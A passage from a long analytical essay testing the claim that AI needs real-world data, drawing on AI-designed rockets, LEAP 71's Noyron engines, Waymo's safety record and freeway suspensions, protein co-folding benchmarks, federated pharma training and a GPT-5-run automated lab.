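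Both predictions were too high by a similar proportion. Multiplying them by 0.83 gives 281 and 473 metres, within about 2 per cent of the measured heights. Two flights are too few to establish that the same correction would work for a third rocket, especially as the team gave the altimeters to its most experienced builder to improve the chance of getting them back. But a few flights may be enough to correct a simulator that is always wrong in the same direction.

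The serious failures mostly happened during recovery rather than the ascent. On the first rocket, the charge that releases the parachute fired about 14 seconds after launch instead of 10, by which time the rocket was moving so fast that the parachute's jolt tore the body apart. On another, the charge apparently fired but the sections stayed together, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed. A third came down safely in a tree but split when people cut it free. The largest, which had also had the most human help, landed in a field, ready to fly again.

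People did a lot of the work on all four rockets. They set the requirements and guided the model through repeated revisions. The first rocket was the 38th version of its design. People also designed the covers for the electronics and one motor retainer in other software, chose the print settings, filled cracks in the plastic with epoxy and assembled the parts. A safety officer inspected each rocket before launch.

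These failures only partly fit Lee's point about practical knowledge that never gets written down. Experienced hobbyists already know that charges can fire late and sections can stick. Pak and colleagues suggest using an altimeter to trigger the parachute, and they think more specialist knowledge of manufacturing and rocketry would make the system's designs more reliable. So before the launch, people could have given RocketSmith much of the knowledge it lacked.

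### What kind of AI Noyron is

LEAP 71 has tested more demanding hardware. Its program, Noyron, takes a specification such as thrust and propellant and produces an engine design ready for a metal 3D printer. Co-founder Lin Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media (2026) that Noyron, unlike ChatGPT, consists of algorithms, physics and rules that people wrote. The same input always gives the same design. If a design is wrong, engineers correct the program.

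Noyron doesn't learn from data as a language model does, though newspapers and partners often describe its output as AI-designed. It therefore provides little evidence about what more training compute can achieve. Kayser said a company could build such software "with laptops and talent". If anything, Noyron supports Lee's view, because its ability comes almost entirely from engineering knowledge that people put into code.

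Some of that knowledge came from outside the company. The University of Sheffield says Noyron designed its first engine "autonomously without human intervention". The university also says its own team gave LEAP 71 practical feedback while the company was writing the program, and that this guidance ensured the engine worked first time. Both statements can be true, since nobody drew that engine by hand but people had already made many of the design decisions when they wrote the rules.

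### Which engines have fired

The table separates what other parties confirm from what only LEAP 71 claims. Thrust is in kilonewtons (kN), and 5 kN can hold up about half a tonne. An aerospike engine's exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle, which in principle keeps the engine efficient from sea level to space.

| Engine | Result | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
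| 5 kN, kerosene | Long burn, June 2024 | The test site, and a magazine that attended |
| 5 kN aerospike, kerosene | Fired at the first attempt, December 2024 | A research institute that treated the metal |
| 20 kN, methane | Reached steady running | Company claim |
| 20 kN aerospike, methane | One burn, then start-up problems prevented more | Company claim |
| 200 kN aerospike, methane | Printed by March 2026, firing planned for later that year | Joint statement with its customer |

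The evidence is best for the first engine. AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) confirms that the engine ran at 5 kN on AEL's test stand at Westcott in England, and TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024) reports on the test from the site. The longer of the two burns lasted 13 seconds, according to Fast Company Middle East, whereas an F-1 burned for 165 seconds.

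Fraunhofer ILT's *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine* confirms that the small aerospike fired successfully at the first attempt. The German institute heat-treated the engine, so it had an interest in the result. The test was still difficult because exhaust at 3,500°C surrounds the spike, as MENews247's *Leap 71 achieves milestone with Aerospike rocket engine test* explains. The engine cooled the spike with liquid oxygen and the outer chamber with its kerosene fuel.

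LEAP 71 needed real-world data to get that far. The copper engine stayed cooler than expected in the June firing, and the company then updated Noyron's heat model and aerospike design rules, according to TCT Magazine. Methane brought new difficulties because its density changes a lot with temperature and pressure. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* reports the company's claim that the bell-nozzle version burned its propellants with more than 93 per cent efficiency. The aerospike reached full pressure in only one burn, and LEAP 71 planned to improve its engines' ignition system.

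Kayser says in 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* that such firings provide "crucial data that can only be obtained in the real world", which agrees with Lee's view.

The company says it has fired a new engine about every four weeks for 18 months, which makes roughly 20. Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that each one worked, although the methane aerospike evidently worked less well than the others. Without a full list of the engines, with predictions made before each firing, outsiders can't calculate how often Noyron gets a design right. But even two successes at the first attempt would be impressive by the standards of the 1960s, when Rocketdyne had to try one injector after another.

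The difference in size is the main reason not to compare the F-1 too closely with LEAP 71's 20 kN engines. The F-1 produced more than 300 times their thrust, and its worst problem, combustion instability, had been much easier to cure in a smaller engine. LEAP 71 could also draw on sixty years of published engineering that Rocketdyne didn't have.

The 200 kN engine will be a better test. Aspire Space (2026), the rocket company that plans to use it, announced in March that a printer had made it in one piece on the first attempt, in 289 hours. This shows that the design can be manufactured, but doesn't show whether the engine will burn steadily. Test firing was due to begin in the third quarter of 2026, according to TCT Magazine, but by early October neither Aspire Space nor LEAP 71 appeared to have reported a firing. LEAP 71 is also designing a 2,000 kN engine, and a company statement on Zawya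 says both large designs will include the pumps. A test of the combustion chamber alone would miss pump faults such as the F-1's broken vane.

### Whether rocket firms will have the best AI

Lee predicted that rocket companies or their partners would build the best AI for designing rockets. None of these three systems started at a rocket company. RocketBench came from an AI laboratory, RocketSmith from a university and a hobby club, and Noyron from a firm that calls itself a software company.

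When customers kept delaying their own tests, LEAP 71 rented a commercial test stand and collected the data itself. This also weakens the idea that owning a stand protects established firms. Renting is easier for a 5 kN engine than for a 200 kN one, though, and Aspire Space says the 200 kN engine will go to a dedicated stand.

Even so, LEAP 71 now develops engines for Aspire Space under a multi-year contract, so it counts as a partner. This makes Lee's forecast rather hard to refute, since anyone with useful rocket-design software will sooner or later work with a rocket builder. His more interesting prediction was that knowledge would stay divided among many separate AIs. If LEAP 71 served several rocket makers and put what it learned from each into Noyron, a single program could hold knowledge from all of them, though customers might forbid this in their contracts.

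The London company PhysicsX offers an arrangement closer to what Lee expects. According to Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization*, it trained a model on tens of thousands of simulations of generic shapes, and customers then adjust the model with their own simulation results. Each customer can keep what it adds. A competitor with enough computing power could also produce such simulation results, but records of real firings would be much harder to replace.

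Simonds worries that models trained in simulators could work out knowledge that governments now restrict. If they could, Lee would be wrong to assume that people who know how to make weapons can keep that knowledge from an AI. RocketBench gives some support for the worry, because its small model found good designs after seeing only one example design file. But the model had an accurate simulator, and the measurements needed to check a simulator of restricted hardware may be restricted as well.

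Public projects may also give a misleading picture of who is ahead. A rocket maker that had trained a good model on its own firings would have little reason to publish it, and export rules would limit what the company could release. SpaceX is the obvious company to watch because it has its own engine test data and now owns the AI developer xAI. To measure how much such data improves a model, someone would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the two on engines not yet fired.

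## Driverless cars: simulated driving and miles on the road

A hobby rocket has to deal mostly with air and gravity, which simulators describe fairly well, but a driverless car also has to deal with people. In his second Understanding AI essay, Lee used driverless cars as his main evidence that simulation can't take AI far beyond human ability.

### King's objection and Lee's answer

Lee wrote the essay in reply to a reader, Isaac King, who had commented on Understanding AI that chess is less special than Lee had claimed. King argued that the real world also follows simple rules, the laws of physics, but has far more possible moves. Chess already has too many sequences of moves to search in full, so programs use rules of thumb to choose which to examine. Lee's own student program, for example, valued a rook at five points, a figure that isn't in the rules of chess. King suggested that an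 AI could simulate the physical world and train a neural network on the results, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself.

A simulation needs to start from the right conditions as well as follow the laws of physics. A chess program can read the starting position off the board, but to simulate a street, someone has to find out how wet the road is, how fast each car is going and what each driver intends to do. Lee gives the example of China simulating an invasion of Taiwan. China would need to know the soldiers' morale and whether Taiwan has weapons that China doesn't know about, and no AI could deduce these from first principles.

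Lee accepts that simulation can teach simple physical skills. OpenAI trained software in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and the skill carried over to a real hand, with some caveats. He thinks simulation becomes far harder when a task involves other people. To predict how a police officer will direct traffic, a simulator would have to reproduce the officer's thinking as well as his movements. No computer can do that, so the simulator's builders have to simplify, and they need recordings of real traffic to check whether they have simplified too much. Lee therefore thinks that developers can build a good simulator only after collecting real-world data, and that it can't replace that data.

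He also argues that simulators leave out failures nobody has thought of. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can throw a rocket off course. Engineers who know this can add sloshing to the simulator, but they could also simply design the rocket to prevent it. If they don't know, they will probably account for it in neither the simulator nor the design.

This is too strong, because known parts can interact in unexpected ways. Chess programs find traps that no person had noticed, using only the rules of the game. A traffic simulator could similarly reveal that two ordinary manoeuvres are dangerous together. Lee's argument works better when the simulator lacks something altogether, such as a kind of vehicle or a way that people behave. Suppose a situation arises once in 100 million miles. A fleet that has driven 20 million miles has an 18 per cent chance of having met it. If it hasn't, and nobody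 thinks to add the situation to the simulator, the fleet could drive billions of simulated miles without meeting it.

### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

Lee's example was Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reported in 2021 that its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads and that its software had driven another 20 billion in simulation. Lee calculated that the simulated distance was about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Waymo's cars already crashed less often than the average driver. But they had trouble with unusual traffic and with following directions from police officers and firefighters, and they did not carry passengers on freeways without a driver. Lee concluded that Waymo's cars did not seem to be superhuman drivers.

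By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
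| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

Some of the counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known. For example, three serious crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1 to 15 per cent of that rate, or a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent.

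Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and total mileage in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent.

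Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, with results for the first 56.7 million miles. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, and concluded that this was a lower rate than for human drivers.

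The average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and many people drive old cars. To account for the old cars, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims for recent models driven by people. Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths, and the cities in the study get hardly any snow.

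### Freeways, roadworks and floods

Waymo started offering freeway rides in 2025, so that part of Lee's evidence went out of date. But the company has since had to stop them twice. It paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed them at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The second stop followed more incidents in November. On 5 November three cars entered another closed section, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

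California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

These are much the same weaknesses that Lee described, but they don't fit his argument about unknown failures very well. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). The company had also studied the fault in detail. It recalled 3,871 cars in June (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*), and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave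 too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

So Waymo knew about the problem, had plenty of data on roadworks in general, and had one of the best driving simulators in the world. Yet the regulator pointed out, in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that the November incidents came after the company had made its corrections. Waymo hasn't said how it tested those corrections, but it presumably used simulation. If it did, either the simulated roadworks differed from the real ones in some way that mattered, or the tests didn't include the right cases. Either would support Lee's view that succeeding in a simulator is different from succeeding on the road, and easier.

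Waymo has had similar trouble on ordinary streets. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars after some passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In April 2026 an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove into it anyway. The car failed in deciding how to respond, not in detecting an unfamiliar hazard.

### How Waymo combines road data and simulation

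Waymo starts from recordings of real driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of these recordings, covering 5.6 million miles, to study how Waymo's models improve with more data and computing power. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.

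The team trained 84 models and found a pattern like the Chinchilla law. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. But driving needed much more data than language. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so more of the compute went to processing examples. The team suspects this is partly because most driving is uneventful. A car might drive straight ahead for hours before recording anything new for the model to learn from.

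Next, the researchers adapted the models to drive a car in simulation. Each test lasted 30 simulated seconds, and the model chose an action ten times a second. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others were models that had learned from recordings and could react to the car. Failures fell steadily as training compute rose.

This is good evidence that data and compute together make a better driver. It is weaker evidence about the effect of compute alone, because the larger training runs also used more examples. The test also couldn't have detected superhuman driving. A model failed if it caused a collision or if its progress along the route was very different from the human driver's, so a car that found a safe and much quicker way through the traffic would have failed.

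The team also trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users, and these models could still predict how Waymo's own car would move. Ten miles of this observed driving were about as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Because Waymo's cars recorded all of this traffic, the result may not hold for recordings from other vehicles.

In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator that relies less on the company's own recordings. Waymo (2026) says it built this "world model" on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it to generate the data the car's sensors would record, including lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Engineers can type a request for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also take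 a recorded drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way.

Lee assumed that a driving simulator could contain little that the fleet hadn't recorded. The world model weakens this assumption, though a Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators do have that limitation. The world model still depends on real-world data, but other people filmed it, usually for other reasons. If enough people have posted videos of elephants online, the model can simulate an elephant without a Waymo car ever having encountered one.

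But a simulated elephant can look realistic without behaving realistically, and an engineer still has to think of asking for one. Waymo could have the computer invent scenes at random, though somebody would then have to decide which of them could really happen. The announcement also gives no evidence that training or testing in these scenes has made the cars safer. One of its examples is a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. The incident in which a real car drove into a flood happened two months later. The company may not yet have used such scenes to improve its cars' software, but being able to generate them didn't prevent the incident.

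### Tesla and the value of more miles

Comparing Tesla with Waymo gives a rough check on whether the amount of data decides which company is ahead. Tesla's customers drive millions of cars fitted with cameras, so it can record far more driving than Waymo can with a fleet of thousands. If recorded miles were decisive, Tesla should be well ahead.

Tesla isn't ahead, at least in driverless taxis. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox did not yet match Waymo's scale. Six months later, the newspaper's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) still called Waymo the virtually undisputed leader. It also reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, though that doesn't mean the regulator had found a fault.

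Tesla and Waymo differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of data. Tesla relies on cameras without lidar and set out to sell cars to private owners, whereas Waymo built a taxi service one city at a time. A larger service also isn't necessarily safer, and the insurance institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage figures for the other companies. A proper test would be to train the same software for the same car on different amounts of data.

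Still, Waymo's own research gives good reason to doubt that miles alone are worth much. To keep the quality high, Baniodeh and colleagues used only miles driven by Waymo's trained safety drivers, not autonomous ones. They then removed duplicates and looked for interesting situations. Millions of ordinary commutes may teach a model as little as extra physics textbooks would teach the student in Lee's first essay. Tesla's advantage would be greatest for rare events, provided its cars save the right few seconds and send them back.

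### What the record does to Lee's argument

Lee's judgement that Waymo's driving was not superhuman is now out of date for city streets, if the standard is a lower injury rate than the average driver's. This weakens his general argument less than it seems to, because a car that always drives like an attentive person will beat an average that includes tired and drunk drivers, even if it has no driving knowledge that a good driver lacks. Waymo's cars can also request help from a person at a remote centre when their software can't interpret a situation, so people still supply some of the missing knowledge.

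Lee was right that simulation would not remove the need for real driving. He was less convincing when he wrote that AI systems would have to collect data by the same slow methods as everyone else. Waymo's 271 million miles equal about 340 lifetimes of driving, by Lee's own estimate of what an American drives. The company can also use what happens to one car to improve the software in all of them, whereas no human driver can learn from thousands of other people's journeys in this way.

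But the cars had to be fairly safe before they could collect those miles without a driver, and Waymo took about five years to get from 20 million miles to 271 million. It has had to suspend driverless operation on freeways, and says it will keep testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel while the suspension lasts.

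## Biology: the public protein archive and laboratories run with AI

Waymo had to record its own driving, but the developers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, could download most of the data they needed. Laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring protein shapes and putting the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

### How AlphaFold learned from the archive

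A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is hard to measure. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that measuring one protein's structure takes months to years, and that about 100,000 different proteins had a known structure. If each took one researcher a year, at $100,000 for wages and equipment, measuring them all again would cost roughly $10 billion. Yet after decades of this work, experiments covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

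In principle, a protein's shape follows from the laws of physics, so a big enough computer could work it out. Isaac King had this sort of simulation in mind when he challenged Lee. But Jumper and colleagues explain that simulating the atoms took too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins, and that the physical models weren't accurate enough.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a blind test in 2020, learned from experimentally measured protein structures. During training, the network predicted where a protein's atoms would be, and the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its prediction closer to the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). The team used only structures that the archive had released by April 2018.

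AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins. Many proteins have different versions in different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many species are probably close together. This evidence comes from sequences, so nobody has to measure a shape to collect it. One of the databases that AlphaFold searches contains 2.2 billion sequences.

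AlphaFold's accuracy dropped sharply when it found fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein, but going beyond 100 brought little gain. The team also tested it without two of the largest sequence collections. Removing either one lowered accuracy by less than a point on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, so each could largely make up for the loss of the other.

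The third source of training data was AlphaFold itself. The team used an early version to predict the shapes of about 356,000 sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of three quarters predictions and one quarter PDB data. Adding the predictions considerably improved accuracy, which counts against Lee's view that synthetic data can only summarise the training set. But the sequences were real-world data, so the team also used information that the PDB didn't contain.

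AlphaFold 2 did not need an exceptional amount of computing power. Training it took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, or some 34,000 core-hours. AlphaZero used 20,000 chip-hours, on an older kind of chip, to surpass Stockfish at chess, so the two efforts were broadly similar in size.

In the blind test, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8. AlphaFold did nearly as well on 3,144 newer structures with no close match in its training data, with a median error of 1.46, so it had evidently learned something general about how proteins fold. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

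This success supports Lee and his critics about equally. The biologist James Rothman writes in *Starting at Go* (2023) that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work. The failure of pure simulation suggests that computing power could not have replaced that work at the time. But the archive was open to everyone, and the blind test had 146 entries. AlphaFold won by such a wide margin mainly because its developers had found a much better way to learn from public data, though DeepMind probably also had more computing power than most of its rivals.

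### Drugs unlike those in the archive

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. A chemist who knows exactly how a molecule fits in the pocket can often see how to improve the molecule. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts the shape of the protein and the position of the molecule together. Researchers call this co-folding, and several other groups have built similar models.

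Evolutionary data is much less useful for predicting how drugs bind. Mutations in a protein's thousands of relatives give clues to its shape, but there is no such record for a newly invented molecule. The models have to learn how drugs bind from the examples in the PDB, which has few structures of any one drug-like molecule bound to different proteins.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a test called Runs N' Poses to measure how models perform on complexes unlike those examples. It contains 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules that the PDB released after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they tested. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. They calculated the score by multiplying how much of the pocket the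 two complexes share by how well the two molecules overlap in shape and chemistry. If the complexes share 80 per cent of the pocket and the molecules overlap by half, the similarity is 40.

A prediction counted as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its measured position and most of its contacts with the protein were right. All four models did worse as similarity fell. They usually found the right pocket and got its shape roughly right, but put the molecule in it the wrong way.

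Averages hide this because most new structures resemble old ones. About three quarters of the molecules in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, an online version of the test with 2,073 complexes, has only 76 in the least familiar group (similarity below 20), compared with 477 in the most familiar group.

In September 2026, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* compared four models on 90 molecules from the least familiar group. It also tested whether its method, SoupFold, could improve three of them.

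| Model | Correct out of 90 | With SoupFold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 26 (29%) | not tried |
| ESMFold2 | 25 (28%) | 26 (29%) |
| Protenix | 19 (21%) | 23 (26%) |
| OpenDDE | 14 (16%) | 22 (24%) |

With only 90 molecules, a gap of one or two means nothing. But even the best model was wrong about seven times in ten.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise how molecules sit in their training examples. As evidence, they tested a crude alternative that found the most similar training complex and copied its molecule's position. For familiar complexes, this method came close to AlphaFold 3 when judged only on the molecule's position. They also compared Boltz-1 with its successor, Boltz-2, which was trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries. These entries made more of the test complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 was no better than Boltz-1 on complexes that were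 equally unfamiliar to both. Adding entries at the archive's usual rate would be a slow way to cover the enormous number of possible drugs.

The unfamiliar complexes were not inherently harder. An ordinary docking program calculates how well a molecule fits a rigid pocket. When Škrinjar's team gave one the measured shape of each protein with its drug attached, it did about as well on unfamiliar complexes as on familiar ones. Researchers don't have that shape until they do the experiment, so the program started with part of the answer. Still, the result suggests that physics can supply some of the information missing from the training examples, if a model can first predict how the protein changes shape around the drug.

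*MIRAGE* (2026), another study from September, found larger drops when it tested models on new families of proteins. DiffDock-L, a docking model, was right 54 per cent of the time on well-represented families and 18 per cent on new ones. Boltz-2 fell from 66 per cent to 2 per cent when it had only the protein's own sequence. Boltz-2 normally gets related sequences too, so this was a harsh test, but it shows how much such models can depend on related sequences.

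The study also covered predictions of how strongly a drug binds. A simple program that received no information about the drug reached a correlation of about 0.64 with the measurements, slightly better than the 0.59 that co-folding models managed overall. It could do this because some protein families bind most of their tested molecules strongly and others don't. On families absent from its training data, its correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33. A model can therefore score well on a conventional test while using almost no information about the drugs.

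A study of a single enzyme is more encouraging. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* found that AlphaFold 3 placed 94 per cent of new molecules in the right part of the enzyme's active site, compared with 83 per cent for an older docking program. It also reports accurate predictions for molecules unlike those in the training data. But finding the right area is the easier part, and laboratories had already studied this enzyme with other molecules attached. The models may be quite useful to a company improving drugs for a well-known target, but much less useful for a new target.

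### Better models, or knowing when to measure

The best reported result is from IsoDDE, a system that Isomorphic Labs hasn't released. The company announced in February that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar Runs N' Poses complexes (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The blogger Philipp Dubach gives the figures as 50 per cent for IsoDDE and roughly 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3. If the company's claim is right, Škrinjar's conclusion applies to one generation of models rather than to everything that can be learned from the available structures. But in its announcement the company doesn't explain how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from additional data, the same uncertainty that makes progress in language models hard to interpret.

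Even an unreliable model saves experiments if chemists know which predictions to trust. Each model gives its predictions a confidence score. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) found that these scores barely help to choose between predictions for the same complex. They took 25 predictions per complex from each of seven models. The most confident prediction was correct 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for one picked at random. In about three quarters of cases the choice couldn't matter, because the 25 predictions were all correct or all wrong.

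Agreement between the predictions was a better guide. When all 25 were right, they differed from one another by 0.3 ångströms on average, and when all were wrong, by 3.1. Broster and colleagues turned this into a score. For each prediction, they measured the distance δ to each of its three nearest neighbours among the other 24, and averaged over all of them:

S = 1 − average of min(δ, 2)/2

If every prediction has neighbours at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 ångströms, the average of δ/2 is 0.2 and S is 0.8. If no prediction has a neighbour within 2 ångströms, S is 0. Given one complex the model got right and one it got wrong, S is higher for the right one about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the usual confidence score.

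Here more computing power is useful even without new data, because a laboratory can run the model 25 times and measure only the complexes for which the predictions differ. The extra runs don't reveal the right answer in those cases. The predictions can also match and be wrong, so chemists would still want to check any that an expensive decision depends on.

### Five drug companies train one model

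Drug companies have many of the missing structures in their files. Each has measured thousands of its experimental molecules attached to their target proteins, and has good commercial reasons not to publish the results. According to Lee's argument, each company should therefore train its own AI on its own data.

Five drug companies have worked with Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University to improve OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the project through the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, which the Berlin company Apheris runs. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

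They used a technique called federated learning. In its usual form, each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, so no company sees another's structures. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back for another round. If one company has 6,000 structures and another has 2,000, the average might give the first company's changes three times the weight.

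Apheris' *Federated Learning* says that each company contributed several thousand structures and that the training took less than ten weeks. It reports that the shared model was better at predicting how proteins and molecules fit together than the public OpenFold3 or any model trained on one company's data alone, and that it was reliable for a wider range of molecules. Apheris organised the project and sells the technology, and its summary does not state how large the gain was.

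The size of the pool is also unclear. Apheris told R&D World that the companies have about five times as much structural data directly relevant to drug discovery as the PDB. But five companies with several thousand structures each would have a few tens of thousands in total, and the same article says the public OpenFold3 was trained on more than 300,000 experimental structures. The two claims are consistent only if Apheris counts a small part of the PDB as directly relevant. That may be reasonable, since most PDB structures weren't made to develop a drug.

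The comparison with the single-company models matters most for Lee's argument. If it holds up, each company gained from the others' knowledge and would have ended up with a worse model on its own. Four founding partners apparently thought the first round was worth extending, even though they compete with one another. They have already set up a further network in which they will pool structures, measurements of how strongly molecules bind, and results from large screening experiments (Apheris' *Federated Network* describes the terms).

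If co-folding models memorise their training examples, as Škrinjar's results suggest, a partner might learn about a rival's molecules by querying the shared model about the rival's target. Outsiders get none of the pooled data, and the companies decide together who can use the model, so the knowledge stays proprietary, though a group now holds it instead of a single firm.

Škrinjar and colleagues recommend such pooling and also mention a public alternative, the OpenBind consortium, which plans to measure new structures on a large scale. Measuring new structures would take longer than opening the companies' files, but it wouldn't require the companies' consent.

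### GPT-5 and 480 plates of reactions

Measurements that nobody has yet must come from new experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model, GPT-5, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to see how quickly an AI could learn from experiments it designed. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the results in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

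The task was to make protein cheaply without living cells. Biologists break bacteria open and collect the liquid, called lysate, that contains their protein-making machinery. They then add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and a source of energy. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another. Earlier in 2025, Olsen and colleagues had reported a mixture that made a green fluorescent protein for $698 a gram.

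In each round, GPT-5 wrote designs for plastic plates with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. Software rejected any design the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots then dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each mixture glowed, which shows how much protein it contains. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

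| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no example mixtures or results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, data-analysis tools, Olsen's paper, better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results of round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff wrote criteria for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

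The six rounds took six months, with the last three taking only two months. The counts of mixtures add up to about 28,000, slightly below the paper's total of 29,527 for these rounds. Including other tests, the project tried about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than Olsen's, and produced 3.04 grams per litre, 27 per cent more.

GPT-5 made basic design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. Before it had seen Olsen's paper, GPT-5 also suggested several ingredients that later proved important and were already in that paper's winning mixture. It presumably worked these out from published biochemistry, reducing the number of experiments needed, as Bostrom expects a cleverer designer to do.

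### How much of the gain was GPT-5's

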